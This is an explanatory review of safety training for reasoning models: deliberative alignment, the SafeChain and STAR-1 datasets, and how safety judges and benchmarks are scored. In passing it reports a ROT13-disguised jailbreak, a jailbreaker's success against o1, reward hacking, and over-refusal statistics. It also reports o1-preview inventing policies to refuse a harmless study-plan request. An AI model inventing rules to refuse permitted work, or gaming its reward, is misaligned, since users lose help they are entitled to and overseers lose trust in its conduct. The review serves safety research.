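# Safety training on chain-of-thought data: whether it works and how much depends on how the data are built

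## What safety reasoning data are and how their effect is measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of thought, often many hundreds of words long, before it gives a final answer. The extra text helps with mathematics, programming and other problems that take many steps. It also changes how the model handles requests it should refuse, such as a request for help with fraud, and many openly available models handle these requests worse as a result. Since late 2024, developers have tried to fix this with safety reasoning data, which are training examples where the chain of thought considers whether and how to answer. The best-known method is OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written safety policies. University groups have since built similar open datasets.

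An ordinary chat model has no chance for such consideration because it starts answering immediately, but a reasoning model can turn towards refusal anywhere in its reasoning trace. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that the trace influences the answer. For each of 1,946 prompts, four open models each wrote five traces, and then five answers per trace. Answers that shared a trace varied much less than answers that shared only a prompt. Sometimes the opening sentence was enough to determine the outcome. When the researchers made one small model begin its trace by noting that "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", all 15 continuations ended in refusal. When the trace began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit" the same crime, the continuations complied almost completely, with a mean score of 0.98 out of 1.

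### What one training example contains

A safety training example consists of a prompt, a reasoning trace and an answer. For instance, an invented harmful prompt might be, "How do I kill my neighbour's dog without anyone finding out?" The trace might read, "The user wants to kill someone else's animal and hide it. That is cruel and illegal, and naming any method would help them do it. There may be a real dispute behind this, perhaps about barking, and I can help with that." In the answer, the model declines to help harm the dog and suggests mediation or a complaint to the local council.

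The harmless prompt uses similar words: "How do I kill a Python process without losing my data?" Its trace might read: "Killing a process means stopping a running program, which harms nobody. The user should try the gentle termination signal first, because it gives the program a chance to save." The answer then explains the commands. A dataset with only harmful prompts could teach a model to refuse any prompt containing the word "kill", which is why many datasets include both kinds.

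Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* that conventional refusal training, which doesn't include reasoning traces, is shallow because the model learns to spot surface signs of harm and produce a stock apology. In two ordinary chat models, they switched off the attention heads (small components of the network) that carried the most information about reasoning problems. A simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could then no longer separate true from false answers to reasoning problems, but it still separated safe from unsafe material almost perfectly. This shows that the models can recognise harmful text without those components, but not how they come to refuse. In a more direct test, the paper compared training with and without traces. On average, 26.0% of attacks succeeded against Llama-2-7B, an older model from Meta, after training on safety examples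 without traces, compared with 7.6% after training on examples with them.

### How a model learns from the examples

Write $x$ for the prompt, $t$ for the trace and $y$ for the answer, and let $\pi_\theta(t,y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes that trace and answer when it receives that prompt. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the parameters to make the examples in a dataset $D$ as probable as possible:

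$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,t,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(t,y\mid x)\big]$$

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so this logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The trace usually has far more tokens than the answer, so it supplies most of the terms. SFT trains the model to imitate everything in the trace, including any bad habits that precede the right conclusion.

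Reinforcement learning (RL) needs prompts and a way of scoring responses, but no example responses. The model writes its own trace and answer, a reward function $R$ scores them, and training raises the expected score:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ (t,y)\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,t,y)\big]$$

A program can check the answer to a math problem but not whether a response is safe, so the reward for safety usually comes from another model. For the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". DeepSeek also warned that long training against a reward model can lead to reward hacking, where the model being trained finds responses that score well but aren't what people want, as had happened with its reward model for helpfulness.

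In the experiments that follow, distillation means SFT on responses written by a stronger model, the teacher. DeepSeek trained six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, on about 800,000 samples produced with R1. To make safety reasoning data, researchers give the teacher harmful prompts along with a distillation prompt, which is an instruction, for example, to weigh the risks before answering.

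DeepSeek's small students became the field's standard test models. Most open experiments use models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026 or R1, which has 671 billion. Model size affects the results. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the share of safe responses to a standard set of harmful requests rose from 19.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter student to 55.3% for the 70-billion one and 84.7% for R1. The difference between the 70-billion student and R1 also reflects their training, since R1 went through RL with the safety reward model and DeepSeek gave its students only SFT.

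### The gap between reasoning models and ordinary ones

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) tested two models of the same size on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions in seven categories of harm. A reward model scored the responses from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning safer responses. For deception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.35 and the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.91. For harmful information, the scores were 0.37 and 0.90. The researchers also tested Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.90 for deception with its thinking mode off and 0.71 with it on.

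The first comparison probably overstates the effect of reasoning on safety. Its baseline is the general-purpose Instruct model, but DeepSeek built its 7-billion-parameter student on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found no documented safety training for the distilled models. The student looks much less deficient when compared with a more closely related model. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports scores of 66.5% for the student and 70.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on a Chinese-language safety test. Much of the AttaQ gap may therefore come from the student's lack of safety training.

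Some of the loss of safety does seem to come from the reasoning. The Qwen3-8B result compares a model with itself. Jiang and colleagues also compared DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the safety-trained model from which DeepSeek had made it, and found that the student was less safe. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a wider audit, compared reasoning models with matched ordinary ones. It reported that the safety score fell from 80% to 20%, while accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 49.8% to 70.8%. The audit also found that training for reasoning can make models refuse too much. Models that had learned to reason through SFT refused 82.7% of harmless moral questions, up from 0.5%.

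"Ordinary" models also vary in how safe they are. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct, a conventional chat model, complied with about 70% of a set of clearly harmful requests. A reasoning model would probably not look much less safe by comparison.

### Safety, over-refusal and general ability

Studies of safety training need to report over-refusal and general ability as well as safety, because a model that refused every request would have a perfect safety score but be useless. Studies report safety as either the safety rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a safe response, or the attack success rate, the share that get an unsafe one. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes it as refusal that spreads beyond the harmful prompts it was meant for. General ability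 usually means accuracy in mathematics, coding or science, and researchers call the loss of this ability through safety training the safety tax.

Improving one of the three measures often worsens another. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B on one set of safety reasoning data and cut its average attack success rate from 60.0% to 6.7%. Over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 10.7%, and average accuracy in mathematics and coding fell from 80.0% to 76.6%.

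Six tests recur throughout this literature. Several of them include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

| Test | Contents | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Just over 300 requests that break common usage policies | Safety |
| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks written by language models with tactics from real conversations; Jiang and colleagues use 250 | Safety under attack |
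| HarmBench | 400 harmful requests in the test set, some of them about copyright | Safety |
| XSTest | Harmless requests that look dangerous, alongside truly harmful ones | Mainly over-refusal |
| MATH-500 | 500 high-school and competition problems | General ability |
| AIME 2024 | 30 problems from an American mathematics competition | General ability |

Some of these tests are small, so differences of two or three points between methods are weak evidence that one is better. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so Zhang and colleagues averaged four runs of the test. Their over-refusal figures rest on 150 XSTest prompts, so the rise from 2.7% to 10.7% is a rise from 4 refusals to 16.

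### Why scores from different judges do not compare

Few research groups can afford to have people read thousands of long responses, so most use a judge, which is either a classifier trained to detect unsafe text, such as Meta's Llama Guard, or a general chat model with grading instructions. Judges differ in what they count as compliance. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 graded the same sample of 190 exchanges under the same instructions, and GPT-4o counted 12.1% as compliance while GPT-5.2 counted 4.7%. Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

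How closely an automatic judge matches human labels depends on the responses being judged. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled responses. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, with some false alarms, while three chat-model judges caught between 6% and 65%. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 200 responses, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 93%. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four common judges did little better than chance against 6,642 human labels. But people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, and they found 5,205 of them harmless. These were hard cases, so the near-chance result should not be applied to ordinary refusals of plain requests.

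Jiang and colleagues tested four judges on 272 responses from reasoning models, comparing their judgments with human labels. Searching for stock refusal phrases was 70.2% accurate, and Llama Guard was 88.2% accurate. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) adopted Llama Guard because of its accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues also used a version of it. Jia and colleagues did not use Llama Guard, so an AttaQ score of 0.78 in their work does not measure the same thing as a safety rate of 78% elsewhere.

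Comparisons within a single study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) warns against comparing its attack success rates with those from papers that used other judges, but defends comparing two conditions on the same prompts with the same judge. However, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied with the model that wrote the responses, so even with the same judge, training that changes a model's style could change its score without making its responses more or less harmful.

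Scores also depend on which text the judge receives. The StrongREJECT evaluator, a scoring method that shares its name with the set of requests, takes only the final answer. Other studies also submit the trace. When DeepSeek tested R1 on HarmBench without its external safety filter, the model scored 58.0% with the trace hidden and 35.0% with it shown, compared with 67.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary model. Copyright-related requests, such as those for song lyrics, accounted for much of R1's poor performance on HarmBench.

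Further training can unintentionally change the kind of text that judges grade. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B initially completed its reasoning on 249 of 288 harmful requests, and its final answers complied with 44% of the requests. After fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, it almost stopped reasoning and completed a trace in at most 50 of 676 test responses. The judges were then mostly grading direct answers instead of the end of a chain of thought, so the compliance rates before and after fine-tuning did not measure the same thing.

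## OpenAI's deliberative alignment: training on reasoning about written policies

*Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes the safety training behind o1 and OpenAI's other o-series reasoning models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits it as the first method to align reasoning models with purpose-built chain-of-thought data. OpenAI saw two faults in earlier safety training. Models had to answer immediately, even when a request was complicated, and they had to infer the rules from large sets of labelled examples without reading the rules. To teach the rules directly, OpenAI trained the model on reasoning that refers to the company's written safety policies, which it calls safety specifications.

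### One prompt through the pipeline

OpenAI illustrated the method with o1's response to a disguised request. The user asked how a porn site could take payments that the police could not trace. The user wrote the question in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and told the model to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message. OpenAI did not say whether this prompt was in the training data, but suppose it was.

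Training starts from a reasoning model that OpenAI has taught to be helpful without any safety data. This model can decode the cipher and would probably then recommend a payment method.

Each safety prompt has a category label, such as "privacy" or "illicit wrongdoing", and each category has its own policy. OpenAI puts the matching policy into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a later OpenAI paper, adds that the model is instructed to consult the policy, decide whether to comply or refuse, and answer accordingly.

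The model then writes a trace and an answer. The published o1 trace gives an idea of what OpenAI wants. In it, the model decodes the message, notes the user's wish to avoid the police, and writes, "Let's check the policy." It classes the request as seeking help with wrongdoing, treats the cipher as an attempt to get around the rules, and refuses in one sentence.

Another reasoning model with access to the same policy serves as the reward model and scores each response, and OpenAI discards examples with unsafe answers. No person writes or labels the responses.

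OpenAI next deletes the policy from the prompt, leaving the ROT13 message, the trace and the refusal. SFT then trains the original helpful model, which wrote the trace and refusal, to reproduce them from the message alone. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) points out that several later projects used a different model to write the examples.

In the final stage, RL, the model writes new responses to safety prompts, and the same reward model, again given the policy, scores them. Payment advice would score badly and a suitable refusal would score well. The model no longer has to copy a particular trace, so it can learn whatever reasoning leads to good answers. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar et al., 2024) also compares the stages separately and concludes that SFT gives the model a strong starting habit, which RL refines.

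### Why OpenAI deletes the policy

Let $s$ be the policy for the prompt's category and $\pi_0$ the helpful model at the start. Leaving the filter aside, the SFT stage solves

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(t,y)\sim \pi_0(\cdot\mid s,x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(t,y\mid x)\big]$$

The policy $s$ affects which traces and answers go into the dataset, but the model in training receives only $x$. Maximising this expression is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi_0(\cdot\mid s,x)$ and $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$, a measure of how far apart the two probability distributions are. The model therefore learns to respond without the policy as it used to respond with it. The general technique is called context distillation, and *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes deliberative alignment as the first use of it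 to produce detailed safety reasoning.

If the policy stayed in the training prompt, the model could copy the relevant rule from it, and training would do little to make the model memorise the rule. OpenAI would then have to supply the policy with every request. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* notes that this makes the context long, because the system can't identify in advance which rules will matter. For example, a simple filter might not attach the policy on wrongdoing to the ROT13 message, which looks like gibberish until the model decodes it. A model trained with the policy deleted from the prompt has to recognise the category of request and recall the rules itself.

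Memorised rules have disadvantages too. When OpenAI revises a policy, it has to generate new examples and train the model again, although the automatic pipeline makes this cheaper than collecting new human labels. The model can also recall rules that don't exist. For the *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI used GPT-4o to search 102,443 responses from o1-preview, an early version of o1, for signs of deception. GPT-4o flagged 180 responses, and in 91 of these the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one published example, a user wanted a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. The model reasoned that universities warn applicants against cheating with AI, called the task "doping" and refused. The search covered only apparent deception, so it could have missed other misremembered rules.

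### How the method differs from constitutional AI

Anthropic had already trained models with written principles in constitutional AI, which also replaces many human judgements with a model's. According to OpenAI, constitutional AI uses the principles only to produce training labels, so the model being trained is never shown them. For the ROT13 request, a labelling model might use the principles to mark a refusal as better than payment advice. The model being trained would learn to prefer the refusal but would have to infer the reason from many such labels. Deliberative alignment includes the reason in the training text, because the trace refers to the rule and applies it to the request.

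This difference arises mostly in the SFT stage. During RL, deliberative alignment also has a model with access to the rules score responses, much as constitutional AI does. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* sums up the method as "constitutional AI + chain of thought", which is a fair description of the RL stage but leaves out that the model memorises the policy.

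OpenAI also contrasted deliberative alignment with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its draft while answering a user. Self-Refine gives the model time to reconsider, but it follows a fixed sequence of steps and involves no training on safety rules.

### How o1 performed

OpenAI compared o1 with other leading models of late 2024, namely its own GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its main chart plotted resistance to jailbreaks on StrongREJECT against willingness to answer the harmless prompts in XSTest, and o1 had the best combination. The announcement gave no figures for the individual points. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), published two months later, gives figures for o1, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which is a larger model that answers without a chain of thought. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

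| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, most effective jailbreaks | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAI's harder refusal test, safe responses | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts answered | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Text with images, safe responses | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Text with images, harmless prompts answered | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

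The StrongREJECT score, goodness@0.1, measures safety against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each request. GPT-4o's 0.37 is therefore close to a worst case and does not mean that most jailbreaks worked on it. The rise to 0.87 is still very large. Model size does not seem to explain it, because GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model and scored slightly below GPT-4o.

The improvement on XSTest is much less certain. In December 2024, the o1 system card reported scores of 0.924 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for o1. By February, GPT-4o's score had fallen by about three points, as much as the gap between the two models that month. Model updates may be the reason, since OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* says that comparison figures come from the latest versions of live models. The earlier o1-preview had also scored higher than o1, at 0.976. The evidence for fewer over-refusals is stronger on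 prompts with images, where o1 answered twice as many harmless prompts as GPT-4o but also gave a few more unsafe responses.

OpenAI also had an advantage on its own refusal tests, because it had trained o1 on its policies and an automatic grader checked whether responses broke OpenAI's policy. This is a sensible way to test whether o1 learned the rules, but a model from another company could lose points for following that company's rules where they differ from OpenAI's.

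The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, thought the method worked well against the jailbreaks of the day, but pointed out that people had designed them for models without this training. New attacks could target the chain of thought. In the GPT-4.5 system card, o3-mini, a smaller o-series model, responded safely only 26% of the time on a set of attacks that testers had developed against it, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 63% for o1. OpenAI considered the low score unsurprising because the attacks were made for that model. By the same reasoning, o1 may have benefited from tests full of attacks made for older models. The Decoder reported that a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, got o1 and o1-pro to write adult content and instructions for a Molotov cocktail after initial refusals.

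Mowshowitz's larger worry was that a model judges the responses during training, without human feedback, so an early mistake could grow. OpenAI did have people evaluate the model after training. He expected them to catch errors they could recognise in the outputs, but not a model that follows the written rules while pursuing something else.

### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI published the steps of the method but did not release the training examples, say how many it used, or give the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts. The o1 system card describes the model's wider training data only as a mixture of public data, data from partners and datasets built in-house.

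Comparing o1 with GPT-4o cannot fill these gaps because the models differed in too many ways. OpenAI had given o1 large-scale RL for general reasoning as well as the policy training. It had also trained o1 to prioritize system messages over developer instructions, and developer instructions over user messages, which could help against some jailbreaks. According to the system card, o1 also inherited earlier training in refusing harmful requests. It is unclear how that fits with a pipeline that starts from a model trained without safety data.

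Guan and colleagues' comparison of SFT and RL separated the two stages, but it could not show whether other developers needed OpenAI's policies, its filter, a very capable starting model or a particular number of examples. A group that wanted to copy the result had to choose all of these for itself.

Yuan and colleagues later tested a change to deliberative alignment in a more controlled experiment. They had found that o3, which OpenAI trained with this method, fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance but refused to give the same information when the wording was more suspicious. Its training had taught it to choose between complying and refusing, so it relied too much on the user's apparent intent.

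For GPT-5, they kept the two-stage pipeline but changed the instruction that accompanies the policy. The model could now answer fully, give only safe general guidance, or refuse and suggest alternatives. They also changed the RL reward to

$$r = h \cdot s_{\text{safe}}$$

where $h$ is a score for helpfulness and $s_{\text{safe}}$ a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a safe but useless refusal earns little. Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final answer, so the reward does not directly grade the trace.

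To test the change, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to comply or refuse and the other to follow the new behaviour. Both had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the new version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe on malicious requests. Its safe responses to malicious requests were also more helpful, by an average of more than one point on a four-point scale. This comparison is much better evidence about a training choice than the one between o1 and GPT-4o, but the instruction and the reward changed together, so their separate effects are unknown.

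*STAIR* (2025) reports an attempt to reproduce deliberative alignment on open o1-style reasoning models. The researchers took 25,000 safety-related prompts and a set of policies written by o1-preview, which they organised by hand. They asked the model to reason from the policies about whether to refuse, then used the successful refusals for SFT, without the RL stage. The model refused more plainly harmful questions afterwards but remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. The cause could be the missing RL, the substitute policies, the weaker starting model or the filter that kept only refusals. Without OpenAI's data, the researchers could not restore the original components one at a time to find out.

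## SafeChain and STAR-1: 40,000 examples against 1,000 selected ones

In early 2025, two research groups publicly released safety reasoning datasets. SafeChain, led by the University of Washington, has 40,000 examples that passed a simple automatic check. STAR-1, led by the University of California, Santa Cruz, has 1,000 examples, and its builders rejected about 40 candidates for each one they kept. Both groups used SFT without RL, so their datasets are easier to compare with each other than with OpenAI's method.

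### How Jiang and colleagues built SafeChain

Jiang and colleagues started from WildJailbreak, a collection of about 260,000 prompts that also supplies the test of the same name. They took 12,500 prompts of each of four kinds: plain harmful requests, plain harmless ones, harmful requests disguised as jailbreaks, and harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student model wrote five responses to each prompt. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five safe, and then added one of the five, picked at random, to the dataset. The dataset has 22,112 harmless prompts and 17,888 harmful ones.

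The paper describes no safety policy or special instruction for the teacher, so the traces show how the 70-billion-parameter model reasons without such guidance. The teacher wasn't especially safe, with a safety rate of 55.3% on StrongREJECT. Requiring five safe responses out of five guards against refusals that happen by chance. It also removes the prompts that the teacher handles unreliably, which are probably the ones where a smaller model most needs an example. About 28% of the harmful prompts were removed, compared with 12% of the harmless ones.

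Jiang and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model on SafeChain for two passes through the data. Its safety rate rose from 36.4% to 53.4% on StrongREJECT and from 49.6% to 61.2% on WildJailbreak. They also trained the same model on the same prompts with safe answers from GPT-3.5, which contain no reasoning. That version's safety rates reached 95.2% and 96.8%, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. The SafeChain version gained much less safety but kept its programming score, at 39.6%.

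### How STAR-1 went from 529,816 prompts to 1,000

Other researchers had found that about 1,000 well-chosen examples could teach mathematical reasoning as well as much larger sets, and Wang and colleagues expected the same to hold for safety. They collected 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 existing sources, two of which, WildJailbreak and BeaverTails, supplied about 84% of the total. They then removed prompts that shared runs of words with another prompt, used very similar vocabulary or had nearly the same meaning. They also removed prompts that closely resembled questions in their own tests, leaving 40,961.

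GPT-4o sorted the prompts into eight categories of harm, such as self-harm, privacy and intellectual property. The group wrote a policy for each category, drawing on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The policy on violence, for example, requires the model to refuse requests for help building weapons but allows factual answers about historical battles. The group gave DeepSeek-R1 each prompt with the matching policy and instructed it to cite the relevant passages in its reasoning and decide whether to refuse, give a safe partial answer or comply. As in deliberative alignment, the finished example includes the prompt, trace and answer but not the policy.

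GPT-4o then scored every trace and answer from 0 to 10 on three criteria:

- whether the reasoning and answer were safe, honest and helpful;
- whether the trace used the content of the relevant rules and no others;
- whether the reasoning was logical and consistent with the answer.

Only 2,368 examples, about 6%, got full marks on all three. The second criterion covers style as well as safety, so a sensible refusal loses marks if its trace names the policy without using its content.

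The last step reduced the 2,368 to 1,000 while evening out the sources and categories. At each step, let $p_s$ be the share of the remaining examples that come from the same source as example $x$, and $p_c$ the share that belong to the same category. The discard score of $x$ is

$$P_{\text{discard}}(x)=p_s\,p_c$$

when both shares are at least average, and zero when either is below average. The paper does not define the two averages, but they are presumably the mean share of a source and the mean share of a category. Wang and colleagues call the score a probability, but they use it as a ranking: they remove the example with the highest score, recalculate, and repeat until 1,000 remain.

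Suppose there are ten examples from two sources, A and B, in two categories, violence and privacy. Source A supplies four violence examples and three privacy examples, and source B supplies two and one. The average share is 0.5 for both sources and categories. A violence example from A scores $0.7\times0.6=0.42$. All the others score zero, because B and privacy are both below average. The rule therefore removes one of A's violence examples, and another in the next round. Eight examples remain, five of them from A, and each category has four. A's violence and privacy examples tie at $\tfrac58\times\tfrac48\approx0.31$, so the rule could remove either kind next. It never removes an example from a source or category with a below-average share, however common the example is in the other respect.

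Wang and colleagues made five passes through the 1,000 examples, for a total of 40 parameter updates. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this took only 45 minutes on eight graphics processors.

### STAR-1 against SafeChain on the 7-billion model

Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student on each dataset and on two variations, a random 1,000 examples from SafeChain and a "medium" STAR-1 set of 1,000 examples with an average score of 7.7 out of 10. Besides StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, they tested the models on JBB-Behaviors, which has 100 harmful requests, and on 370 toxic messages from WildChat, a record of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama Guard judged all of the responses. Reasoning is the average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, programming and science or general knowledge. All figures are percentages.

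| Training data | StrongREJECT | JBB | WildChat | WildJailbreak | Average safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 37.0 | 58.4 | 50.0 | 45.4 | 60.4 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 | 66.8 | 58.0 | 80.0 | 63.6 | 67.1 | 60.6 |
| SafeChain, 40,000 | 64.9 | 64.0 | 84.3 | 69.2 | 70.6 | 59.7 |
| STAR-1, medium scores | 93.3 | 92.0 | 76.2 | 74.0 | 83.9 | 57.7 |
| STAR-1, top scores | 99.0 | 98.0 | 88.4 | 87.6 | 93.3 | 57.4 |

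Training on all 40,000 SafeChain examples instead of 1,000 raised average safety by only 3.5 points, and the score on StrongREJECT fell slightly. Training on the 1,000 top-scored STAR-1 examples gave an average 22.7 points higher than training on all of SafeChain.

STAR-1 reduced the model's general ability more, lowering its average reasoning score by 3.0 points, compared with 0.7 for the full SafeChain. The programming score fell from 73.8% to 68.3%, and the model solved two fewer of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, though its MATH-500 score rose by about a point. Wang and colleagues report an average loss of 1.1 points across five models. The 7-billion-parameter model lost the most, while the largest, with 32 billion parameters, gained 1.3 points.

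The medium set is the most useful control in this experiment. It has the same teacher, policies, pool of prompts and number of examples as the top set, so the 9.4-point difference in safety mostly reflects selection by score. On the 1.5-billion-parameter student, the difference was 14.3 points. But the experiment doesn't separate the three criteria. Under GPT-4o's scoring instructions, a safety mark of 6 or 7 means a response has minor harmful elements, so some medium examples may have trained the model to give slightly unsafe answers. Others may have lost marks only for citing an irrelevant rule. The prompts in the two sets also differ. R1 probably earns full marks most easily on requests that plainly call for refusal. If so, the filter selects simpler prompts as well as better reasoning.

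The comparison with SafeChain is harder to interpret because the two datasets differ in almost every way. STAR-1 has a much stronger teacher, prompts from 18 sources instead of one, written policies and a different filter. Wang and colleagues credit its policy-based reasoning, and note that even the medium set beat 1,000 SafeChain examples by an average of 13.4 points across two models. But nearly all of that lead came from StrongREJECT and JBB, which consist of direct requests. On WildChat, the medium set did slightly worse than SafeChain. If the policies had made the model better at judging harm in general, the improvement would probably have been more even across the benchmarks.

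The share of refusals in the training data may account for part of the difference. Every STAR-1 prompt is harmful, but more than half of SafeChain's are harmless, and a random 1,000 of its examples contain only about 450 harmful prompts. A shortage of harmful prompts can't explain the difference, because the full SafeChain has nearly 18,000 of them and still did far worse than STAR-1. But the harmless examples train the model to answer, which could make it less likely to refuse.

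Over-refusal results support this. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, trained small Qwen3 models on each dataset and tested them on harmless XSTest prompts. The 0.6-billion-parameter model originally refused 5.2% of these prompts. It refused none after SafeChain and 22.4% after STAR-1. The 4-billion-parameter model refused 0.8% originally, 2.0% after SafeChain and 6.8% after STAR-1. Wang and colleagues also noticed over-refusal and tried adding harmless examples to STAR-1.

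### The December 2025 retest

Jia and colleagues compared SafeChain and STAR-1 with R2D-R1, another safety reasoning dataset, on the 7-billion-parameter student and on Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on. They measured safety with AttaQ and AIR-Bench, which covers 314 specific risks taken from regulations and company policies. Safety scores run from 0 to 1, and AIME 2024 scores are percentages.

| Training data | 7B: AttaQ | 7B: AIR-Bench | 7B: AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B: AttaQ | Qwen3-8B: AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B: AIME 2024 |
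|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2 |
| R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 39.6 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 60.1 |
| SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 42.6 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 67.6 |
| STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7 |

STAR-1 again did much better than SafeChain, whose 25-point gain on the 7-billion-parameter model disappeared and which did serious damage on Qwen3-8B. SafeChain had preserved reasoning better than STAR-1 in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but here it lowered AIME 2024 scores on both models, while STAR-1 did not. Jia and colleagues blame SafeChain's looser filtering and noisy examples. That fits the ranking of the two datasets, but it doesn't explain why the same SafeChain examples helped in one study but not in the other.

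Jiang and colleagues trained on SafeChain for two epochs, apparently in batches of eight, which comes to about 10,000 updates. Jia and colleagues trained on it for one epoch in batches of 256 at half the learning rate, or about 156 updates, because longer training had hurt reasoning. Too little training could explain why the 7-billion-parameter model barely changed. But STAR-1 doubled that model's AttaQ score in about 20 updates, and SafeChain did change Qwen3-8B a great deal, in the wrong direction.

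The choice of judge may matter more. Llama Guard selected SafeChain's examples and also graded the models in both favourable studies, so training on SafeChain pushed them towards responses that Llama Guard accepts, which need not be refusals. AIR-Bench uses GPT-4o to count refusals, and the AttaQ scores come from a reward model. A model that learned to discuss a dangerous subject harmlessly could therefore score better with Llama Guard without improving on AIR-Bench.

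The AttaQ test may also favour STAR-1, because AttaQ is one of the dataset's 18 sources and supplied about 1,400 prompts to the original pool. Wang and colleagues removed prompts that resembled their own tests, but AttaQ was not one of those tests, so some of its questions may have been in the training data. However, STAR-1 led by a similar margin on AIR-Bench, which was not a source.

### Two more retests, on StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak

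Two studies from 2026, *ThinkSafe* and *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, help narrow the disagreement because they used the same tests as the original papers. In the second, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter student on 1,000 examples from each dataset and used Llama Guard as the judge. The table gives safety rates in per cent. For the two newer studies, these are 100 minus the attack success rate.

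| Study and model | StrongREJECT: untrained | SafeChain | STAR-1 | WildJailbreak: untrained | SafeChain | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, 7B | 36.4 | 53.4 | – | 49.6 | 61.2 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, 7B, 1,000 examples | 36.1 | 66.8 | 99.0 | 50.0 | 63.6 | 87.6 |
| Shen and colleagues, 7B, 1,000 examples | 32.9 | 24.9 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 54.0 | 66.9 |
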